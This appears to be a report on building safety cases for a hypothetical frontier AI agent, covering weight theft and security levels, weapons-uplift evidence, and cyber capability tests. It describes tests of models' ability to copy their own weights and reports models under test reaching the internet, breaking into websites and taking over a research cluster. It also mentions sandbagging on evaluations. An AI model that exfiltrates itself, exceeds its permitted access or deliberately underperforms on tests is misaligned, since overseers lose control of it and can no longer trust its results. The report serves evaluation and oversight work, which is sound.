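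### How secure the companies are now

RAND's five security levels give developers and evaluators a common way to describe protection against theft. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one category of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
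| 5 | Operations to which those states give top priority |

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3.

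The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required. Level 3 is meant to deal with insiders, so the admission fits Rosen's assessment, unless Anthropic meant only insiders who work for a foreign state.

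RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to twelve months. A company that started when RAND published the list in August 2026 could finish between February and August 2027.

Reaching Level 5 would require companies to work differently. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a data center that could run trained models at that level with existing technology. But the design limits outside connections, fixes the software and restricts physical access, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would poorly suit the hypothetical agent, which works on customers' computer systems all day. Rosen also warns that isolating systems and restricting what employees can see could slow the development of new models, which gives companies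 in a close race a reason to delay these measures.

Evaluators should not read a security level as a probability. RAND intended its levels as guidelines and advised against treating them as compliance requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines even level 5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious state attacks. Suppose this means that such an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding over two years. At a constant rate, its chance of succeeding in any six months would be about 2.6%, or 26 times a risk limit of 0.1%.

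A developer at level 3 can therefore defend the claim that amateurs and criminals won't steal the weights, but not the claim that nobody will. For states, it has to estimate the chance of a theft and, in a later step, the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. If the resulting risk is too high, the developer should improve its security before release or tell the decision-maker plainly that the safety case has failed on this point.

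### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic recently postponed a training run partly to improve the security of its model's weights. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In a paragraph reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was primarily to give the company time to improve weight security and the quality of the model's alignment. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

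The timing makes sense for a safety case because the new model has no learned weights until pretraining starts. This is the last point at which the company can finish its defences before there are weights to steal. Feakins and colleagues made a similar argument when they objected to safety cases that begin at deployment.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company has described highly restricted computing clusters that should make its model designs harder to steal. It will extend the delay of its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

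Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The commentator still believes there was a delay. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect its weights from theft, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

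For an evaluator, the larger problem is the condition for ending the delay, because Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. A rule such as "pretraining will start once an outside team confirms level 4" would let someone else check whether the condition had been met, and would commit the company to waiting if the outside team said no.

### Whether an AI system could take its own weights

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the skills needed to copy themselves. Over two years, the success rate in its tests rose from under 5% to over 60%.

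The institute gives models separate tasks for each ability that self-replication requires: obtaining the weights, getting access to computers that can run them, acquiring money or other resources, and keeping the new copies going. The tests instruct the model to do these things, so they measure ability rather than how often a model would try. They also use controlled settings with simplified obstacles, and the institute considered models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

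An average over separate tasks can also mislead. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete the whole sequence only 13% of the time if the stages were independent. A model that did very well on three stages but always failed the fourth would never complete the sequence, even though its average score would be fairly high.

A model can cause the outcome in a safety case, though, without completing the sequence. If the agent sends its weights to an outside machine, they have been exfiltrated even if they never run there. The developer should therefore look at the results for obtaining weights separately, since a model that scores 60% overall could score much higher or lower on the one ability that matters here. The developer should also repeat those tasks on a replica of its own network, where a harmless file of the same size can stand in for the weights.

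More recent evidence comes mostly from accidents. Daily Sabah reports that since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, though without significant consequences so far. Wiblin mentions a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, and complains that the company has not told the full story. If Wiblin's description is accurate, the hack was closer to weight exfiltration than the website break-ins were, since companies may keep weights on such clusters.

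These accidents can't give a success rate, because nobody has published how many opportunities the agents had. But they weaken any argument that the invented agent couldn't get out, since it has much the same skills as the systems involved and some of its copies will work beside the weights. The developer should base its case on controls that would hold against a capable agent and treat any remaining inability as extra protection.

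### Harm without a theft, and a theft without harm

A catastrophe can still happen if the weights never leave the developer's servers. A customer could use the agent for an attack through an ordinary account, or the agent could damage a power network while running on those servers. The other outcomes on the list cover these cases.

The list does not yet cover *distillation*, in which someone trains a second model on the agent's answers so that it behaves similarly. The second model may pick up many of the agent's abilities without its safeguards, and no file leaves the developer's servers. RAND included this kind of mimicry in its study of weight security. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that Amodei has called for a crackdown on distillation.

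Know-how can also leak. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the methods that improve AI systems exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed to a competitor in a short conversation. A rival who learned enough of them could build a similar agent without copying anything from the original.

The developer could widen its definition of "the weights leave" to include all this, but the claim would then be less clear and so less useful. Separate entries in the hazard log seem better. Evidence of distillation comes from customers' accounts, and a suitable event might be "customers acting together collect more than a million of the agent's answers to train another model". The safety team could measure that, within limits, and close the accounts involved.

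The developer should also decide whether harm done by a distilled copy counts as harm caused by the agent. Clymer and colleagues include AI systems that "originate from" the macrosystem, a phrase that may or may not cover distilled copies. Earlier, the developer excluded any new model that its own staff design with the agent's help, on condition that the new model gets its own safety case. A stranger who distils the agent will not write a safety case, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the developer should count the harm.

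Exfiltration can also happen without leading to catastrophe. The Meta and Mistral leaks led to no known catastrophe, although those models were far weaker than current ones. A state might steal the agent to help its own companies and then guard it as closely as the developer did. An engineer might back up the weights to a company data centre that someone forgot to add to the approved list. A thief would also have much less to gain from the agent if another company published an equally capable model in the third month.

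The definition of weight exfiltration should not include exceptions, such as one for copies that the developer recovers within a day. The developer would have to judge each exception while under pressure to find that nothing serious had happened, and it can rarely be sure that nobody made another copy before the recovery. It should instead account for harmless losses when estimating how often a loss leads to a catastrophe. Under this strict definition, the developer will sometimes have to report a failed claim over an incident as minor as a misplaced backup.

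### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run. RAND excluded such models from its study because guarding particular copies has no value once the weights are public. For these models, the claim that the weights will stay on the servers would be false from the day of release.

The rest of the safety case changes as well. The developer can't withdraw a published model, so the case has to hold for as long as people can run the model, rather than for a six-month deployment window, even as other people's methods for improving it advance. The developer can no longer monitor use or check accounts, and users can train good behaviour out of the model. The remaining argument is that the model is too weak to bring about the outcome even if someone is determined to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues use open release as their example of the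 unrestricted conditions under which a developer should make this argument.

Two outcomes could replace weight exfiltration for an open model:

- Someone makes a chemical, biological or radiological weapon with material help from the model or any modified version of it. Before release, a team would try to retrain the model for dangerous work, with at least as much money and skill as the developer expects a misuser to have.
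- A copy of the weights leaves the developer's servers before that team has finished. Security still matters up to the moment of release, because the tests might show that the developer should not publish the model at all.

A cautious developer could also offer the model through an interface for some months first, to learn how people misuse it while the developer can still withdraw it. However, customers who can't retrain the model will reveal only some of what later users might do.

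Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open models. That position depends almost entirely on knowing which models lack dangerous capabilities, and developers seldom run the tests that would show this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed evaluation methods suited to the risks of open models, then reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards they checked, and most met none.

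### The outcome for the invented release

The invented agent stays closed, so the developer can keep the outcome and word it like this:

"Before the six months end, no person or AI system will, on purpose or by accident, put a usable copy of the agent's weights on a machine outside the approved list without written permission from the head of security. The same applies to any other model whose weights the agent can read."

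The claim covers the time before release because a theft during training or testing would undermine the safeguards just as much as one after it. A claim that began on launch day would remain true despite such a theft. The developer should also state what will happen to the weights after the six months, when the agent is no longer on sale. The developer could delete them or keep them under the same protection until a new safety case replaces this one.

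"Usable" needs a definition, since a thief might take the weights in pieces or settle for a reduced version. The developer could call a copy usable if someone could rebuild a model from it that passes half of the agent's standard coding tests. The approved list should name every site, including rented ones, and the head of security should not be able to add a site after the weights have arrived there.

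To find out whether the weights have been exfiltrated, the developer would measure all outgoing data, take a weekly inventory of every copy of the weights, and arrange for government agencies to pass on warnings. If these records have a gap, the developer can't rule out a theft during that period and should tell the evaluators so within a day, although the gap alone doesn't prove that a theft occurred.

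With security at level 3, the developer could support this claim against amateurs, criminals and most employees, and perhaps against the agent itself if the tests on the replica network go well. It could not support the claim against a capable state that badly wanted the agent. In the diagram, the developer should mark the branch for such states as an undeveloped goal and put its best estimate of the chance of theft beside it.

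## Weapons development as an unacceptable outcome

The second outcome on the developer's list is that someone makes a chemical, biological or radiological weapon with the agent's material help. Clymer and colleagues have a shorter version, "AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction," which leaves out several events that a developer would want to rule out.

Taken literally, the sentence applies only to weapons that AI systems make themselves. It would not cover someone who builds a weapon on an AI system's advice, although Clymer and colleagues count human misuse among the causes of catastrophe. The word "develop" excludes weapons that someone buys or steals with an AI system's help. "Mass destruction" might exclude the gas attack in the railway station, which killed 90 people and exceeded the developer's threshold for a catastrophe.

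### Four outcomes in one sentence

Even with the wording repaired, the sentence combines at least four outcomes.

| Who makes the weapon | What they mostly lack without the agent | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who copy a known weapon | Practical skill, and the knowledge to notice mistakes | The agent's help would not make up for this, or novices cannot get the help |
| A skilled group that designs a new weapon | Knowledge from neighbouring fields, or one rare specialist | The agent cannot supply what is missing, or the group cannot get the help |
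| A state that speeds up a programme it already has | Time | The agent would save little time, or the state cannot use it |
| An AI system acting by itself | Hands, materials and a laboratory | The system cannot control equipment or get people to do the work |

Evidence about one row is of little use for judging the others. Clymer and colleagues argue that before a red team can claim to be as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm, somebody has to work out who those attackers are, what resources they have, and how much they want to cause a catastrophe.

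The rows can also overlap. Clymer and colleagues mention AI systems that, of their own accord, collaborate with bad actors on a weapon, which belongs partly to the first or second row and partly to the fourth. Novices who hire a chemist would also fit more than one row. The developer could assign each case to a row by its most skilled participant, so that one team is responsible for it.

States are the hardest case. A government with its own weapons scientists may need the agent only to save a few months, and nobody outside the programme knows how long the work would have taken without it. The government may also store the finished weapon for decades, so the chance that a catastrophe follows is quite different from the chance after a terrorist group builds one.

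### What changes from stage to stage

Someone developing a weapon has to plan it, acquire the materials, produce it and release it. The agent can help most directly with planning, which is mainly reading and writing. Acquisition depends partly on whether suppliers check their customers. Production requires practical skill and working equipment, and release requires access to the site and some luck.

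How much an agent raises the risk depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan, a 20% chance of then getting the materials, a 5% chance of producing the weapon, and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.25%. If the agent makes a sound plan certain, the overall chance doubles to 0.5%. If the agent instead raises the chance of producing the weapon from 5% to 50%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 2.5%. A test that measures only how well people plan can therefore find a large improvement that has little effect on the overall chance, or miss the stage where the agent's help would raise it most.

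Of these stages, completion of the weapon is a reasonable choice for the unacceptable outcome. It is rare and definite, and the police might still find the weapon before anyone uses it.

### Why biological weapons get most of the attention

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it was released, unlike a gas, which harms the people near it. OpenAI estimates that a new agent in the most dangerous class could kill millions, and notes that society would have few safeguards. Much of the relevant knowledge also has medical uses, so refusing every question about dangerous diseases would turn away many honest researchers.

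OpenAI also uses its biological results as an indicator for chemical weapons. This is defensible for a company whose policy concerns thousands of deaths, but it works poorly for the invented release. That developer counts any attack with more than 50 casualties, which a chemical weapon could cause, and skill in biology is only a rough guide to skill in chemistry. The developer therefore needs separate chemical tests with its own chemists.

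OpenAI's first framework tracked all four kinds of CBRN weapon, as its governance framework does now. The 2025 Preparedness Framework, however, demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has not given capability levels. The need for fissile material and the secrecy of the subject explain most of why these weapons get less attention. Neither reason applies well to states, some of which have both the material and the secrets. OpenAI's research category comes close to the third row of the table, since it includes help that would speed up a nuclear programme "while remaining undetected".

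### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI each define two levels of model capability for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic and High and Critical at OpenAI. The lower levels concern known weapons and people with modest training, while the upper levels mainly concern new weapons. These definitions come from OpenAI's framework and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company published with the model on 1 September.

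| Level | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploying it |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit |
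| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat with no human involved |

Google DeepMind's equivalent covers all four kinds of weapon. The September 2025 edition of its framework set the threshold at giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale, in scenarios Google chose beforehand. This classifies people by money and equipment instead of training, so it would cover help to a poor expert but not to a rich novice, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds would do the reverse.

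These levels measure capability, not outcomes, but they determine which argument the developer can make. If the agent might be able to guide a novice through the work, the developer can't argue that it is too weak and has to show that safeguards would keep its help from reaching the wrong people. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified good enough safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that OpenAI still applied the 2025 levels in late October.

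Small differences in wording change what each level covers. CB-1 covers weapons that people "obtain", while OpenAI's High level covers only those they create. Only OpenAI's Critical level covers a model working without people, since both of Anthropic's levels involve a person or a team. No level in the table is specifically for state programmes. A state could count as Anthropic's "well-resourced team", but OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as terrorism by non-state actors.

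### What Anthropic found for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (22 September 2026). It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed CB-1, so it treats the model as if it has and adds protections. These include classifiers that check conversations in real time, controls on who may be exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security for the model weights. With these in place, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low, but "still not negligible". The safety argument about novices thus depends on the safeguards, much as the CBRN argument from Feakins and colleagues does.

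The argument that Opus 5.5 won't enable new weapons depends on what the model can't do. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The earlier system card lists those weaknesses as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence on technical matters, and mistakes that take expertise to notice.

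The last weakness is less reassuring than the others. A mistake that only an expert would notice could ruin a novice's project, but a group with its own experts may correct it, and CB-2 is mostly about such groups. The developer of the hypothetical release could rely on these mistakes to some extent against novices, but hardly at all against trained scientists.

A model can also stay below CB-2 and still be dangerous when skilled people use it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The same document, *Claude Fable 5*, adds that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Both statements can be true because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, and a model that only doubles the speed of a team that already has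 one doesn't meet that definition.

Anthropic had changed that definition not long before. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the older wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. That describes many more groups than the new wording does. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". As a result, "not CB-2" means something different in documents from before and after the change.

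*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes how little evidence supports that conclusion. The judgement relies heavily on experts' opinions, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, though it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers suspect that one automated test gave the model too small a budget to show what it could do, and they estimate that the human participants in that test had two to ten times the resources.

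On a scale from 0 to 4, two of the three chemists rated the model's help a 3, comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it a 0, nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. With ratings this far apart, the average depends mostly on whom Anthropic happened to ask. A safety case should plan for the 3, because an attacker needs only one good way of using the model.

### The laboratory trial

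The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received only safety training and four hours of training on how to use language models. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

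The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is one person, and chance could easily explain it.

Other results favoured the models. People with access to them did better in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also finished growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate drawback, no effect and a substantial advantage.

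The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but this is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The task was so hard that few people in either group succeeded, and the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

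Even the modest estimate of 1.4 could matter to a safety case. Suppose 20 groups try to make a weapon during the six months, each with a 0.05% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the agent multiplied each group's chance by 1.4, that would rise to about 1.4%, or to about 2.6% at the top of the interval. The agent would then add about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, which is four to sixteen times a risk limit of 0.1%. This calculation is crude because the trial measured single tasks rather than whole projects, and because a finished weapon doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. But whether a "modest uplift" adds only a modest risk depends on how many groups try and how likely they were to succeed without the agent.

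### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial sets a baseline for 2025, but several of its features have conflicting implications for the hypothetical release.

Some features made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, so nobody had to acquire these without attracting attention. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The models had no classifiers, while customers of the hypothetical release would have to get past one.

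The work was also harder because participants worked alone, could not study at home, and had only eight weeks. A determined group could share the work and take a year. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those who had access never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of practice alone may not explain the weak results. But people who have used AI systems at work every day for a year would probably ask better questions.

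Models have improved since the trial. The ones tested often got details wrong in the hardest design task, and participants couldn't tell. An AI agent that made fewer such mistakes might remove the obstacle that stopped them, or they might then be held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the second possibility. Extrapolating from the trial can't settle the question. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and an evaluator should reject a safety case for a 2026 model that relies mainly on this trial.

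Anthropic's 2026 exercises with human participants used newer models, but the participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The developer of the hypothetical release would have to commission its own trial, using the agent itself and enough participants to detect a difference, or admit that it doesn't know how much the agent helps a novice with laboratory work. Such a trial takes months, so to have the result before launch, the developer would have to test an early version of the agent and explain why the finished one is no more helpful.

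### Why good written answers do not show that anyone would build a weapon

Most of the published evidence comes from written tests, because they are quick and safe. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. The researchers chose the models in the laboratory trial partly because those models also did well on such questions, but only about one in twenty participants completed the central tasks.

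Part of the gap comes from who writes the questions. An expert writing a test uses the right terms and includes the facts that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and may describe the problem in a way that leads to a useless answer. If the answer is wrong, the novice has no way to notice and may lose two weeks on it. Over time, participants with language models came to see the models as less useful, while participants without them came to see them as more useful.

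Planning exercises have a similar limitation, because a plan can get full marks for steps that its author could never carry out. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used a version of Claude without safeguards, and others had only basic internet resources. If graders gave higher marks to the groups with Claude, that would show only that the model improves plans.

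Grading can also be inaccurate. Anthropic intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. The test may fail some valid approaches and pass some useless ones.

A model's test score also depends on how often it refuses to answer. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in a test of risky biological knowledge, Rosalind answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and refused 9.4%, while Astra answered 63.3% correctly and refused 29.2%. Reporting Astra's score as a measure of what the weights can do would therefore understate the danger from anyone who found a way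 around the refusals. To correct for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. Rosalind's was 85%, above the company's 80% guideline for the High level. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical, and cautioned that its tests don't fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

Written tests are more informative when a model fails them than when it passes. An agent that couldn't answer basic questions even after training on similar ones would be unlikely to be able to guide anyone through laboratory work. The agent in the hypothetical release would do well on these tests, so the developer has to treat its scores as a reason for stronger safeguards and better tests.

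### Why failure by novices does not clear experts

Participants in the laboratory trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Many of the problems that stopped them would not stop a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, recognises a failed experiment, and can tell a sensible suggestion from a wrong one. A biologist would therefore benefit more from the agent's strengths and be less hindered by its weaknesses.

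In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, biologists on the company's expert panel gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

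In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic reports no team that tried it without one, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, a model that lets a general biologist plan a defence as well as a specialist may also let one plan an attack that well.

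Skilled misuse is also a practical concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The phrase "could support" leaves the scientists' intentions open. Experts' intentions are hard to judge because their dangerous requests may look the same as their ordinary work.

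There are far fewer experts than novices, and most have a career to lose, so a developer may reasonably estimate that fewer experts will try. It has to make that estimate openly, with help from people who study terrorism, because a low number of attempts and a low chance of success per attempt are separate claims. The novice trial supports only the claim that novices have a low chance of success per attempt.

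### The outcome for the invented release

The developer could word the outcome like this:

"No person, organisation or AI system will use material help given by a copy of the agent during the six months to make or obtain a chemical, biological or radiological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, even if they make or obtain the weapon after the six months end."

The word "could" means that the claim fails even if luck prevents the harm, such as when police seize a working weapon an hour before an attack. The six-month window applies to the agent's help, even if the weapon is finished later. Help from a stolen copy after the window closes falls under the weight exfiltration outcome.

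In borderline cases of "material help", the developer could ask outside specialists to score the help on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means help that a junior specialist could put together from published work. That would be nearly useless to an expert but might help a beginner a great deal, so it would make sense to count help as material from 1 upwards for novices and from 2 upwards for skilled groups.

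Because someone could finish a weapon in secret, the developer should also track an earlier event that it can see, such as "the agent gives a customer an answer that outside specialists rate as material help towards a weapon". Reviewers could check a sample of conversations for such answers every week. A single such answer would show that a safeguard had failed and that the developer should reconsider its estimate, though it would not make the claim false.

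In the diagram, the goal then splits by who makes the weapon:

- Goal G2: the outcome above will not happen
  - Goal G2.1: not through people with basic technical training
    - Evidence: testers with similar training try to get help past the refusals and the classifier, and specialists rate what they get
  - Goal G2.2: not through skilled groups without a state behind them
    - Evidence: biologists and chemists make the same attempt separately, and the developer checks who its research customers are and what they work on
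  - Goal G2.3: not through a state programme
    - Undeveloped
  - Goal G2.4: not through the agent acting by itself
    - Evidence: tests of the controls that prevent any copy from operating laboratory equipment or ordering materials without a named person's approval

G2.4 is the easiest of these to defend for now, as long as the developer also forbids customers from connecting the agent to automated laboratories. A customer that wants to make that connection should write its own safety case, as it would for other safety-critical equipment.

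G2.3 stays undeveloped because a state can buy access through an ordinary-looking company, and the developer cannot measure how much time the agent would save it. A government agency might be able to supply an estimate. Without one, the top claim should explicitly exclude state programmes so that readers don't apply the evidence about novices to them.

G2.2 will cause the most trouble in practice. The invented agent does research for businesses, some of which will work on vaccines or pesticides. Safeguards strict enough to stop a skilled group will also block some of these customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by offering the same weights with strict safeguards to the public and with looser safeguards to organisations they have vetted. The developer could do the same, but the looser version would need its own safety case because its users and controls would be different. In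 that safety case, G2.2 would depend almost entirely on how well the developer chooses whom to trust.

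## Cyberattack, sabotage and loss of control as unacceptable outcomes

Stealing the weights and finishing a weapon are each single events, even if they are hard to detect. The next three outcomes on the developer's list are harder to tie to one event. Customers will pay the hypothetical agent to look for security flaws, so much of its legitimate work resembles the start of a cyberattack. Sabotage of a safety test can look exactly like a programming mistake. Loss of control is an ongoing condition, and people might not notice when it begins.

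### The argument that a model is too weak for a cyberattack

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the skill. They call this an argument from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards around it. They write it in a simpler notation than GSN, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The argument runs from a broad claim down to test results:

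1. **Top claim.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because nobody can yet reliably turn test results into a probability of harm.
2. **Conventional and novel attacks.** Conventional attacks resemble past ones, and every other attack is novel, so the two groups cover everything. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer instead offers monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
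3. **Threat models.** For conventional attacks, the developer combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model raises someone without technical training to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. **Proxy tasks.** Testers choose "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. The pass mark should match what an apprentice can do, ideally based on experiments with real people.
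5. **Evaluation.** The model attempts the tasks alone, or with a tester's guidance, or as an assistant to human volunteers.
6. **Evidence.** The developer presents the scores, along with reasons to believe that the testers got the best out of the model. They should have tried good prompts, useful tools and extra training on similar tasks, and should have looked for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

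The developer has to test at least the easiest threat models, since an AI model that can't help a beginner is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ways. This saves a great deal of work if the model fails the easy tests, but if it passes them, the developer can no longer use this argument. The argument also assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for a model, which is often untrue.

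Goemans and colleagues include possible failures of the argument, which they call "defeaters", in the diagram. One is that a developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on. Another is that the list of threat models may have gaps, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. A third is that a state may train the model on a private collection of software flaws, which the testers could not do. The developer of the invented release could also list defeaters, so that an evaluator doesn't have to find every weakness alone.

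However, the template's claim that "the model cannot uplift a non-expert" describes an ability rather than an outcome, so an attack on a hospital would not settle whether the claim had been true. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template measures how skilled an attacker becomes but not how many attacks the attacker can make. A model that let an expert attack a hundred companies a day instead of one might therefore pass, because the expert would be no more skilled.

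### Why it no longer fits the strongest models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. A developer can't credibly tell evaluators that a model is too weak for cyberattacks when it has placed the model in the top category of its own policy.

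On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published independent evidence from a test called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the institute simulated the network of a company that does sensitive research, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

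Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

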